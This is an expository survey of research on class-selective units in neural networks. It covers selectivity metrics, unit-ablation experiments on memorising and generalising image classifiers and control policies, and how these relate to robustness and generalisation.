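# Do class-selective units make trained networks less robust? Evidence from image classifiers and control policies

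## Units, memorisation and what is being tested

A class-selective unit is a component of a trained neural network that responds strongly to inputs of one class, such as photographs of cats, and weakly to all others. If a network relies on a few such units to recognise classes, it could fail badly when one of them is missing or misfires, whereas a network that spreads its information over many units might lose very little. Since 2018, several groups have tested whether class-selective units make networks fragile in this way, mostly in image classifiers and occasionally in networks that control a machine.

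### A small image classifier

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for training and testing image classifiers, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues trained an eleven-layer network on these images for their 2018 paper, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*.

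Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. In the first layer, a filter three pixels wide and three high moves across the picture. At every position, the layer multiplies the pixel values under the filter by a set of weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero (leaving aside a rescaling step). The result is a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter. The first layer has 64 filters and so produces 64 feature maps, which the second layer then filters. The eleven layers have 64, 64, 128, 128, 128, 256, 256, 256, 512, 512 and 512 maps. Three of the layers move their filters two steps at a time, which halves the width and height of the grid, so the late maps are small. A final step converts the last layer's maps into ten scores, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

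Layers of this filtering kind are convolutional. In a fully connected layer there is no filter and no grid. Each neuron receives every number $x$ from the layer before and computes a single output

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b),$$

where $w$ is its list of weights and $b$ a constant. Morcos and colleagues use the word "unit" for one neuron in a fully connected layer and for one whole feature map in a convolutional layer, and the same usage holds below. A unit's activation is its output for a given input. The CIFAR-10 network has 2,816 units by this count, and its designers gave none of them a meaning. They fixed only what the ten final scores stand for. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the errors on labelled examples, and whatever a unit in the middle comes to respond to is a by-product.

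### Fitting examples and learning from them

A network's accuracy on the images it trained on says how well it fits them. Its accuracy on images held back from training says whether what it learned applies to anything else. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set the distinction out in the usual notation. For a classifier $h$ and a training sample $S$, the training error is the share of mistakes on the sample,

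$$L_S(h) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in S : h(x) \neq y\}|}{|S|},$$

and the true risk is the probability of a mistake on a fresh example from the same source $\mathcal{D}$,

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) = \mathbb{P}_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[h(X) \neq Y].$$

The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. Researchers can't compute the true risk directly because the source is unknown, so they estimate it by the error on the held-back test images. Accuracy is one minus error.

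Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a network can reach a low training error even when the labels have no relation to the images. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained ordinary networks on the result. Each image kept the same random label throughout training, which was enough for the networks to fit them. The accuracies below come from runs without data augmentation or weight decay, two common aids to generalisation.

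| Network (Zhang and colleagues) | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one layer of 512 | 100.0% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

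With ten classes, guessing would give a test accuracy near 10%. Zhang and colleagues got these fits without changing the learning-rate schedule, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted images of pure random noise. They can do this because they are so large. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, that requires 123,072 weights, and the Inception network in the table has 1,649,402.

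The two Inception networks in the table share an architecture, a training procedure and a perfect training score, but one classifies most new images correctly while the other does no better than chance. Neither the training score nor the architecture can therefore explain the difference. Classical learning theory doesn't explain it either, because it guarantees a small generalisation gap when the set of functions a network can reach is limited enough, and a network that can fit any labelling is not limited in that way. Why such networks generalise on real data remains an open problem. According to several recent accounts, training favours simple solutions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links that kind of simplicity to accuracy on new data. The difference between the two networks must lie in their weights, and hence in what their units do, which is where Morcos and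 colleagues looked for it.

A memorising network fits its training examples without learning structure that holds for new ones, while a generalising network does well on new examples from the same source. Real networks fall between the two. The fully connected networks in the table, for example, fit every true label but still get about half of the new images wrong. Zhang and colleagues also produced intermediate cases by giving each image a random label with probability $p$. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as $p$ increased. Varying $p$ proved useful because it produces networks that differ in little except how much they had to memorise.

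A network trained on purely random labels still learns something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), a network was trained first on random labels and then on fresh CIFAR-10 images. The earlier training sometimes helped with the new task and sometimes hurt, and the harm came from later layers that had become too specialised. "Memorising" therefore describes how a network relates images to labels, and its early layers may still have learned something about the images themselves.

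### Selective cells and shared codes

The interest in selective units comes from neuroscience. For most of the field's history, experimenters could record from only a few cells at a time, so they naturally asked what made each one fire. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel found that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place in the visual field. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews later work that traced a progression along the visual pathway from edges to more complex shapes. The progression ends with "concept cells", which respond to one particular object or person however it appears, such as the well-known "Jennifer Aniston neurons" that fire at pictures of the actress.

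Convolutional networks are modelled on the layout of that pathway, and researchers study them with the same method. They find or synthesise the images that excite a unit most, then describe what those images have in common. Early layers respond to edges, middle layers to textures and the last layers to recognisable objects. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, list cat neurons, sentiment neurons and parentheses neurons among the discoveries that drew attention in this period.

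A rival view is that networks use distributed representations, in which the joint pattern of many units carries the information and no single unit carries much. Suppose one unit is active for cats and dogs, and another for cats and ships. If both are active, the image is a cat. It is a dog if only the first is active, a ship if only the second is, and a truck if neither is. With hundreds of units, the joint pattern can still determine the class even if each unit is far less informative than these two. According to Barrett and colleagues, brain recordings increasingly support this view, because cleanly tuned neurons are relatively uncommon and ambiguously tuned ones often carry a good deal of information about the task, especially when read as a population.

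*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was an early challenge to the single-unit view of networks. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of activations in one layer when the input is $x$. The usual way to study unit $i$ is to find the images that maximise $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $e_i$ is a list with a one in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random list $v$, which gives a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The images that maximised $\langle \phi(x), v \rangle$ also had something recognisable in common, such as a round top stroke or a lower left loop in handwritten digits. They concluded that the meaning is in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units. The activation of one unit, or of one fixed mixture of units, is usually called a single direction.

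That comparison relies on human judgement of a few rows of pictures, and it covers only the images that excite a direction most. It still undercuts the inference from "this unit has a clear meaning" to "the network stores its knowledge in units". But it doesn't show whether the network uses a given unit. Testing that requires interfering with the unit and observing what happens to the output.

### What "robust" can mean

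Almost every paper on this subject uses the word "robust", which has several meanings. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) compares how different branches of machine learning use the notion and calls it ill-defined. Four meanings matter here.

- Tolerance of lost units. The experimenter fixes the activation of some units at a constant, usually zero, so that they carry no information about the input, and measures how far accuracy falls. This is ablation.
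- Tolerance of noise in the activations. All units stay in place, but the experimenter adds random numbers to their outputs. Morcos and colleagues scaled the noise to each unit's normal variability. Because the noise hits all units at once, it disturbs random mixtures of them, where ablation disturbs them one by one.
- Tolerance of corrupted inputs. The network is intact and the picture is blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded in an ordinary way. Accuracy on such pictures is average-case robustness.
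- Tolerance of adversarial inputs. Somebody has altered the picture slightly and on purpose so that the network gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe these alterations as small but intentionally worst-case, and accuracy on them is worst-case robustness.

Success on one of these need not bring success on another. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial inputs by looking for the smallest change $r$ that makes a classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong label $l$:

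$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where the second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in their legal range. One of their networks for handwritten digits had two hidden layers of 200 units and a test error of 1.54%. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every image. Random noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, made it misclassify 4.3%. So a network can shrug off heavy ordinary noise and be helpless against a faint change that someone has aimed at it.

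The same network shows why none of the four is the same thing as generalisation. It classified more than 98% of new digits correctly, which is good generalisation by any standard, and it had no worst-case robustness at all. How networks can generalise so well when their outputs are so sensitive is a puzzle on which, according to the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), researchers do not agree. Generalisation concerns an intact network and unaltered new examples, whereas each of the four kinds of robustness involves altering something. One can even measure tolerance of lost units without any new examples. Morcos and colleagues did so on the training images, and had to, since a network with random labels has no accuracy on new images to lose. (Learning theory has a further use of the word. *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) contains a proof that a learning algorithm generalises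 if and only if it is "weakly robust", but that is a property of the algorithm that produces the network, and the theorem says nothing about missing units or blurred pictures.)

### Networks that act

A policy is a network that receives the current state $s_t$ of an environment and outputs an action $a_t$. The environment then produces a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state that depends on the action. A complete run of these steps is an episode, and its total reward is the return, which measures a policy's performance as accuracy does a classifier's. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, trained policies for three simple control tasks. In one of them, a cart on a rail must swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there by moving left and right. Their policy network had two fully connected layers of 400 and 300 units, and earned a return of 886.4 on that task when intact.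 Because the task has no labels or classes, it is not obvious what a class-selective unit would be. Errors also accumulate, because a wrong push on the cart changes everything the network receives afterwards, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect the next.

### The questions

The suspicion that selective units make networks fragile is really several claims, and they can be true or false independently. A memorising network might depend heavily on its individual units without the selective ones mattering any more than the rest. People do run these together. Meyes and colleagues, for example, credit Morcos and colleagues with the finding that memorising networks rely more on highly selective units, which fuses two separate results. Each claim needs an experiment of its own:

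- Do memorising networks depend more on single units? Train the same architecture on labels with different amounts of corruption, remove units in random order, and compare how fast accuracy falls.
- Are the units that a network depends on the selective ones? Within one network, score every unit for selectivity, remove each in turn, and check whether the high scorers do more damage when they go.
- Does changing selectivity change robustness? Train otherwise identical networks under pressure to have more selective units or fewer, and measure their accuracy on corrupted and on adversarial images.

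## Measuring how selective a unit is

Two of those three experiments need a score for how selective each unit is. Morcos and colleagues adapted theirs from neuroscience, where researchers summarise a cell's preference by comparing its responses to different stimuli. Their class selectivity index compares a unit's average response to its preferred class with its average response to all other classes.

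### The class selectivity index

For a unit in the CIFAR-10 network, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run a test image through the network and average all the numbers in the unit's feature map. This gives one activation per image. (A neuron in a fully connected layer already has only one.)
2. Average these activations over all the test images of a class, and repeat for every class. This gives ten class means.
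3. Call the largest class mean $\mu_{max}$, and the mean over the other nine classes $\mu_{-max}$.
4. Compute

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}.$$

Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 2.0 for cats and 0.5 for each of the other nine classes. Its index is $1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6$. A unit with the same mean for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. The index depends only on the ratio of the two means, which is $(1+s)/(1-s)$ for a score of $s$, so 0.6 means the unit responds four times as strongly to cats. Units in ordinary networks score much lower on average. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports mean indices of 0.22 and 0.35 for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, which correspond to ratios of about 1.6 and 2.1.

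The index is guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1 only if activations are never negative. Most units meet this condition because their layer replaces negative totals with zero. If $\mu_{max}$ were 2.0 and $\mu_{-max}$ were −0.5, the formula would give $2.5/1.5 = 1.67$, which has no sensible interpretation. For units that can go negative, Leavitt and Morcos first subtract the unit's lowest activation from all its activations. This keeps the index between 0 and 1 but also changes its value, because the index depends on where zero lies. For instance, adding 1 to every activation of the cat unit lowers its score from 0.6 to 0.33.

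*Feature contamination* (2024) uses a different fix for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It puts absolute values in the denominator, so no score can exceed 1. However, any unit with a positive top class mean and a negative overall mean then scores almost exactly 1, however small the difference between the two means. This version also compares the top class with the mean of all classes, including the top one, so a unit active for one class in ten scores 0.82 instead of the 1 it gets under the original formula. Scores from different papers may therefore not be on the same scale.

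Even the original formula gives scores that are hard to compare across datasets. Take a unit that responds equally to cats and dogs and to nothing else. One of the two counts as the preferred class and the other goes into the average of the remaining nine, so with a response of 1 the index is

$$\frac{1 - 1/9}{1 + 1/9} = 0.8.$$

The unit's response does not distinguish cats from dogs, but it scores higher than the first unit, which responds to cats four times as strongly as to anything else. With 1,000 classes, the same unit scores 0.998, because its response to dogs is averaged over the 999 classes other than cats. A unit that responds equally to $k$ of $C$ classes scores $(C-k)/(C+k-2)$, so one that responds equally to 100 of 1,000 classes scores 0.82. A score must exceed 0.8 with ten classes, or 0.998 with 1,000, to rule out a tie for the strongest response.

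A selectivity score also covers only the inputs that were tested. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) makes this point about the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron. The experimenters showed their patient about a hundred images, and one estimate suggests that 50 to 150 others would also have activated the cell. Researchers studying a network can at least run the whole dataset through it.

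### What class means leave out

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation $a$ reduces uncertainty about the class $y$. After sorting the activations into bins, the standard definition is

$$I(A;Y) = \sum_{a,y} p(a,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}.$$

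With ten equally common classes, identifying the class takes $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. The table shows both measures for idealised units that respond identically to all images of the same class.

| Response of the unit | Selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Active for one class only | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Equally active for two classes | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Equally active for five classes | 0.38 | 1.00 |
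| Silent for one class, equally active for nine | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| A different level for each class: 1.0, 1.1, … 1.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| Equally active for all classes | 0 | 0 |

The unit with ten levels identifies every class but scores 0.15. The unit that goes silent for one class carries exactly as much information as the one that is active for one class, but their scores are at opposite ends of the index. The two measures also diverge in trained networks. Morcos and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information than networks without it.

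The index is undefined for dead units, which never activate, because both of its terms are zero. Leavitt and Morcos add $10^{-7}$ to the denominator, which gives dead units a score of 0, the same as an active unit that responds equally to every class.

A mean also does not show how far the classes overlap. The cat unit with means of 2.0 and 0.5 might respond at 2.0 to every cat picture and at 0.5 to every other picture, in which case a threshold of 1 separates cats from everything else. It might instead respond at 20 to one cat picture in ten and not at all to the other cat pictures. Its mean for cats would still be 2.0 and its index still 0.6, but any threshold that includes more than a tenth of the cat pictures would also include every picture of everything else.

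Finally, many features are not classes. A unit that responds to blue backgrounds would get a moderate score from airplanes and ships, so the index would show a weak class preference and miss the unit's strong preference for a colour. Morcos and colleagues did not measure selectivity for features and left open whether their results extend to it.

### Detectors and concepts

Other measures ask whether a unit could serve as a detector, meaning that a high activation reliably indicates one kind of thing.

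- Precision looks only at the images that excite a unit most. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced it in 2015, took the top 60 images for each unit, asked people what they had in common, and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% showed the same thing. Later users take the top 100 or so and count dataset labels instead.
- Top-class selectivity ranks all images by activation and counts how many from one class come before the first image of any other class. It divides that count by the number of images in the class. A unit that scores 100% is what neuroscientists jokingly call a grandmother cell, after a hypothetical neuron that fires only for one's grandmother.
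- Informedness sets a threshold on the activation. It adds the share of the class's images above the threshold to the share of all other images below it, and subtracts 1. A unit's score is the value at its best threshold.

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, replaces classes with concepts. As Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, the method uses 60,000 images in which people have marked, pixel by pixel, over a thousand concepts such as objects, parts, materials, colours and textures. For each feature map and concept, it compares the region where the map is active with the region where the concept appears:

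$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in either region}}.$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. This test can find preferences unrelated to the training labels, such as units for buses in a network that learned only to name scenes. The threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. Gale and colleagues examined the units with the highest published scores for buses. In a VGG-16 network trained on scenes, the highest-scoring unit had a mean activation of 131.9 for buses and 16.1 for everything else. Buses appeared in 45 of its top 100 images, which is 150 times what chance would give, since only 300 of the 100,000 test images showed buses. The unit is clearly related to buses, but it was also active for 64% of the images without one, so nobody could use it alone to find them. In GoogLeNet,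 an ImageNet classifier, the unit with the highest bus score had no buses among its top 100 images.

### The dispute over AlexNet

Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) made the sharpest criticism of the index in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*. They ran about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, which sorts images into 1,000 classes, and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They scored 5,210 units in its last convolutional layer (conv5) and first two fully connected layers (fc6 and fc7).

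| Mean score (Gale and colleagues) | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index, preferred class | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Selectivity index, second-best class | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Precision, top 100 images | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Top-class selectivity | under 0.25% | under 0.25% | under 0.25% |

One unit in fc6 responded most strongly to monarch butterflies but did not detect them reliably. Its index was 0.92, and 95 of its top 100 images were monarchs, but its most common response to a monarch was zero, which it gave to 72 of the 1,241 monarch pictures. In the 2020 follow-up, a threshold high enough to admit only the top 60 images catches 59 monarchs, or 5% of them. The threshold with the best informedness (0.82) catches most monarchs, but more than 99% of the images above it are not monarchs.

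Some of these numbers make units seem less selective than they are. Only about one image in 580 is a monarch, so if a unit exceeded its threshold for every monarch and just 1% of other images, about 85% of the images above the threshold would still be false alarms. Top-class selectivity is even stricter, because a single image from another class can sharply lower a unit's score. AlexNet's output units are each trained to represent one class, yet they average only about 5% on this measure before the network converts their scores to probabilities. Gale and colleagues themselves call the measure too strict or too narrow.

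The second row of the table is stronger evidence against the index. The score for the runner-up class is barely lower, though it should be much lower if a high index meant a preference for one class. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14%. This unit is a real example of the cat-and-dog case. With so many classes, a high index mostly means that the unit has little or no activation for most images. The butterfly unit, for example, had zero activation for 83% of them. Gale and colleagues constructed an artificial extreme case, in which a unit that responds to only one image out of a thousand gets a perfect score.

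The index agreed no better with human judgement. Gale and colleagues generated images designed to excite each unit as much as possible, and asked 333 people whether each unit's images showed a recognisable object. People agreed that there was one for under 5% of the units in conv5 and fc6, compared with 59% of the output units. For the few conv5 units with recognisable images, the object people named never matched the unit's preferred class according to the index. In one case, people saw dogs but the preferred class was computer monitors.

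Leavitt and Morcos cite this criticism but keep the index for two main reasons. First, it is differentiable, meaning that a small change in the weights changes it smoothly, so a training procedure can raise or lower it. Precision changes in jumps because it depends on counting images in a ranking. Second, the index tracked precision in their tests. When they trained networks to have a lower index, average precision also fell, and when they trained for a higher index it rose, except in one of the two networks when the training pushed strongly for a higher index. They suggest that some units in that network had become active for only a handful of images, and they concede that a unit responding to just ten cat pictures would have an index of 1 and a precision of 0.11. They set aside top-class selectivity because they think it mixes a unit's selectivity with the network's accuracy, and they wanted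 to compare the two.

That reply holds for averages over a whole network. It is weaker for rankings of units within one network, where the follow-up study found that the index had a correlation of only 0.38 with precision and 0.14 with informedness. An experiment that tests whether the most selective units matter most depends on that ranking. Gale and colleagues suggest that the flaws of the index may explain why Morcos and colleagues found no special importance in high-scoring units. The objection is stronger for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, where ten classes leave much less room for a misleadingly high score.

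More recent work has not settled on a replacement. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four measures of face selectivity in a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. One was an index of the same form, with the cut-off set at a response to faces roughly twice that to objects. It labelled up to 20% of individual positions in the feature maps as face-selective, while the other three measures, all statistical tests, labelled at most 3%. For whole feature maps, one of the tests labelled the most, up to 35%. None of the four rankings agreed closely with the damage from removing the maps. The index came nearest, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.29.

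### Selectivity rises with depth

Morcos and colleagues found that class selectivity increased from early to late layers in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The AlexNet precision and index scores also rise from conv5 to the layers after it. This fits the older view that early layers respond to edges and late ones to objects, and Morcos and colleagues note that Bau and colleagues found a similar rise for concepts. It is less certain how much of the rise reflects a preference for classes. Only the index rose clearly with depth among the four measures that Lado and Dobs compared, and units that are silent for more images get a higher index whatever they respond to.

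Because of this trend, comparing selective with unselective units across a whole network partly means comparing late layers with early ones. Also, the last three layers of the CIFAR-10 network hold 1,536 of its 2,816 units, so a plain average over units mostly describes those layers. Leavitt and Morcos therefore average within each layer first and then across layers.

### Scores for monosemantic units

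Research on language models has moved from classes to features. A monosemantic unit responds to one coherent feature, such as Python code, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats polysemanticity as the counterpart of what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. A class-selective unit could still be polysemantic if it responded to two unrelated things that both occur in pictures of ships, while the unit for blue backgrounds is monosemantic but not class-selective.

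Most tests for monosemantic units need labelled text. Researchers compare a unit's mean activation with and without a feature, or train a small classifier to predict the feature from the unit's activation and score it on precision and recall, much as the detector measures do for images. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, use a cheaper score that needs no labels and can run during training. For a unit with output $z$ on a given input, mean output $\bar z$ and variance $S^2$, the score is

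$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar z)^2}{S^2}.$$

The score is calculated separately for each input. Its average over all inputs is close to 1 for every unit, so it is informative only when a unit's unusual responses stand out. If a unit outputs 1 on a share $p$ of inputs and 0 otherwise, its score when active is $(1-p)/p$, which is 99 for a unit active on 1% of inputs and 1 for a unit active on half of them. The score also works for negative outputs, and a sharp drop in output for one feature raises it as much as a sharp rise. But it measures only how rare a response is, so a unit active on 1% of inputs that have nothing in common also scores 99.

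Wang and colleagues checked the score on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. They used classifiers to pick the ten most monosemantic neurons in each model. These neurons scored much higher on text with the matching feature than on other text. They also scored higher than ten random neurons, each tested on the feature that suited it best. This is a fairly easy test, because the classifiers had selected neurons whose output changes with the feature, and the score measures departures from the usual output. It shows that the score works for clear cases, but provides little evidence about the many units in between.

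They then scored 1,000 random neurons in each of six models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that a neuron's best feature stood out less in the larger models. They read this as a decline in monosemanticity with scale. But the available features were broad, such as which natural or programming language a text is in. A neuron in a large model that responds to one narrow feature within Python code would not stand out on those labels, even though it is selective.

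## Comparing memorising and generalising networks by removing units

The first of the three experiments removes units in random order, so it needs no selectivity score. Neuroscientists have long studied the brain through the effects of damage, but Barrett and colleagues point out that technical limits make it hard to silence a single chosen neuron. In an artificial network, researchers can silence any unit, run all the images again and then restore the unit.

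### The ablation curve

Morcos and colleagues removed units cumulatively:

1. Train a network and record its accuracy with every unit in place.
2. Put the units in a random order.
3. Fix the activations of the first few units at a constant, leave the weights alone, and measure accuracy again.
4. Continue down the order until no units are left and accuracy has fallen to chance.
5. Repeat with other random orders, since a single order might happen to hit an important unit early. Morcos and colleagues used ten.

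Morcos and colleagues found that fixing feature maps at their mean activations did significantly more damage to their CIFAR-10 networks than fixing them at zero, so they used zero in all their experiments. The mean may do more damage because it is often not a typical value for the unit. For example, a unit that outputs 0 for nine images in ten and 10 for the rest has a mean of 1, which it never outputs. Because the damage depends on the constant, only curves that use the same constant are comparable.

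The table shows curves for two invented networks with ten classes.

| Share of units removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of network A | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy of network B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.1 |

The area under such a curve is the average accuracy in each interval times the width of the interval, added up. For A it is

$$0.25 \times (0.975 + 0.875 + 0.6 + 0.25) = 0.675,$$

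and for B it is

$$0.25 \times (0.8 + 0.425 + 0.185 + 0.11) = 0.38.$$

Network A tolerates losing more units. However, the area doesn't show the shape of the curve. It is 0.55 both for a network whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.1 and for one that stays perfect until half its units are gone and then drops immediately to chance. The area is also smaller for a network that starts with lower accuracy, so it works best for comparing networks that are equally accurate when intact.

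### Corrupted labels

Following Zhang and colleagues, Morcos and colleagues corrupted a chosen share of the training labels, in their case by shuffling them among the images, which keeps the number of labels in each class the same. They did this for three architectures:

- A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They removed units from both layers.
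- The eleven-layer CIFAR-10 network. They removed feature maps from the last three layers only.
- A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, again with removals from the last three layers. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the five highest scores.

In all three, networks trained on corrupted labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels, though more corruption did not always make accuracy fall faster. The curves show accuracy on the training images, and every network started close to 100%, so none had an initial advantage.

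The error bars in this comparison show variation across the ten removal orders, not across repeated training runs. Repeats would be useful because a single memorising network may not be representative. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 copies of a CIFAR-10 network on the same random labels from different starting weights. The copies assigned the same labels to the training images, but their confident predictions on new images conflicted. Still, the effect appeared in three quite different architectures, so it is unlikely to be an accident of training.

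Morcos and colleagues then added random noise to the activations of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. As the noise grew, networks trained on corrupted labels again lost accuracy sooner. Because this noise disturbs random mixtures of units, the result suggests that memorising networks tolerate less disturbance of their activations in general, not just the loss of individual units. The summary "memorising networks rely on single units" is therefore slightly misleading.

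### Networks trained on true labels

A network trained on random labels can only memorise them, so Morcos and colleagues also tested whether the link holds when the labels are correct. They trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the true CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The five networks that generalised best tolerated ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, networks with a larger area under the ablation curve tended to have a lower generalisation error.

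If that link is reliable, the area could be used in place of a held-out test set. Morcos and colleagues tried this with 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of images used in each training step). The rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also drew random subsets of 48 combinations and chose the combination with the largest area from each.

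| The chosen combination was | Chosen by area | Chosen blindly |
|---|---|---|
| the best of the 48 | 13% | 2% |
| among the best 5 | 83% | 10% |
| among the best 10 | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen combination had a test accuracy about 1% below the best available. Choosing by the area therefore seldom gives the best combination, but it reliably avoids bad ones.

The area also changes during training. In one MNIST network, it began to fall when the loss (the quantity that training reduces) on test images started to diverge from the loss on training images, the usual sign of overfitting. In a CIFAR-10 network, area and test loss had a rank correlation of −0.728 during training. A developer with little labelled data could in principle stop training when the area drops, without setting any images aside to check for overfitting. Morcos and colleagues present both uses as proofs of principle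 on simple datasets.

### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout silences a random share of the units at each training step, which amounts to ablation during training. Morcos and colleagues argued that it should protect a memorising network against ablation only up to the share of units silenced in training. A network with spare units can store each piece of information in several of them, but training does not favour making more copies than the network needs to withstand dropout.

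Suppose a network stores three copies of each piece of information and needs ten pieces to recall a memorised label. A piece is lost only if all three copies are lost, so if a share $q$ of the units is removed, the label survives with probability $(1-q^3)^{10}$. This probability is 92% at $q = 0.2$ and 26% at $q = 0.5$.

Morcos and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST networks with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Whether the labels were true or random, the networks lost almost no training accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on random labels. Networks trained on true labels tolerated ablation about equally well at all three dropout rates. At higher rates, networks took longer to train on random labels and fit them less well. Dropout therefore discouraged memorisation, but it did not make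 networks that had memorised random labels robust to ablation beyond the dropout rate.

Batch normalisation had a more general effect. Morcos and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks with it and four without, and those with it were consistently and substantially more tolerant of ablation. They also had lower class selectivity and higher mutual information. In the networks without batch normalisation, a large fraction of the feature maps were either highly selective or dead.

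Comparing networks with and without batch normalisation cannot establish that the networks became tolerant because their units became less selective, since batch normalisation may affect tolerance in other ways. The comparison also cannot show whether the selective units within one network matter more than the others.

### Does the area predict generalisation, or only the training settings?

The learning rate could also explain much of the correlation among networks with true labels. Morcos and colleagues varied it deliberately to get a wide range of generalisation errors, and a badly chosen learning rate might lower both test accuracy and tolerance of ablation without either affecting the other. The 200 networks also fell into clusters with a jump in area between them, as one would expect if a few learning rates led to distinct kinds of solution. Morcos and colleagues suggest that the jump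 may come from the limited set of solutions that training finds, but note that it does not account for the whole correlation, because area and error were still negatively correlated within clusters. The 192-network sweep has the same problem, since it varied only learning rate and batch size and the 0.914 figure pools all the combinations.

Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, ran a closely related test that separates the settings. They removed individual weights instead of units. Their measure, prunability, is the smallest fraction $\alpha$ of its weights that a trained network $f$ can keep before its training loss $L$ rises by more than 10%:

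$$\min \alpha \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(f_\alpha) \le 1.1\, L(f),$$

where $f_\alpha$ is the network with the other weights set to zero. They computed it for 324 CIFAR-10 networks, once removing the smallest weights first and once removing weights at random, and compared it with the generalisation gap.

The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The first column covers all the networks, and the others compare networks that differ in only one setting. The last row shows results for an alternative measure based on margins, which are how far the training images are from the point where the network would change its answer.

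| Measure (Kuhn and colleagues) | All networks | Dropout rate | Depth | Width | Data augmentation | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prunability, smallest weights first | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Prunability, random weights | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
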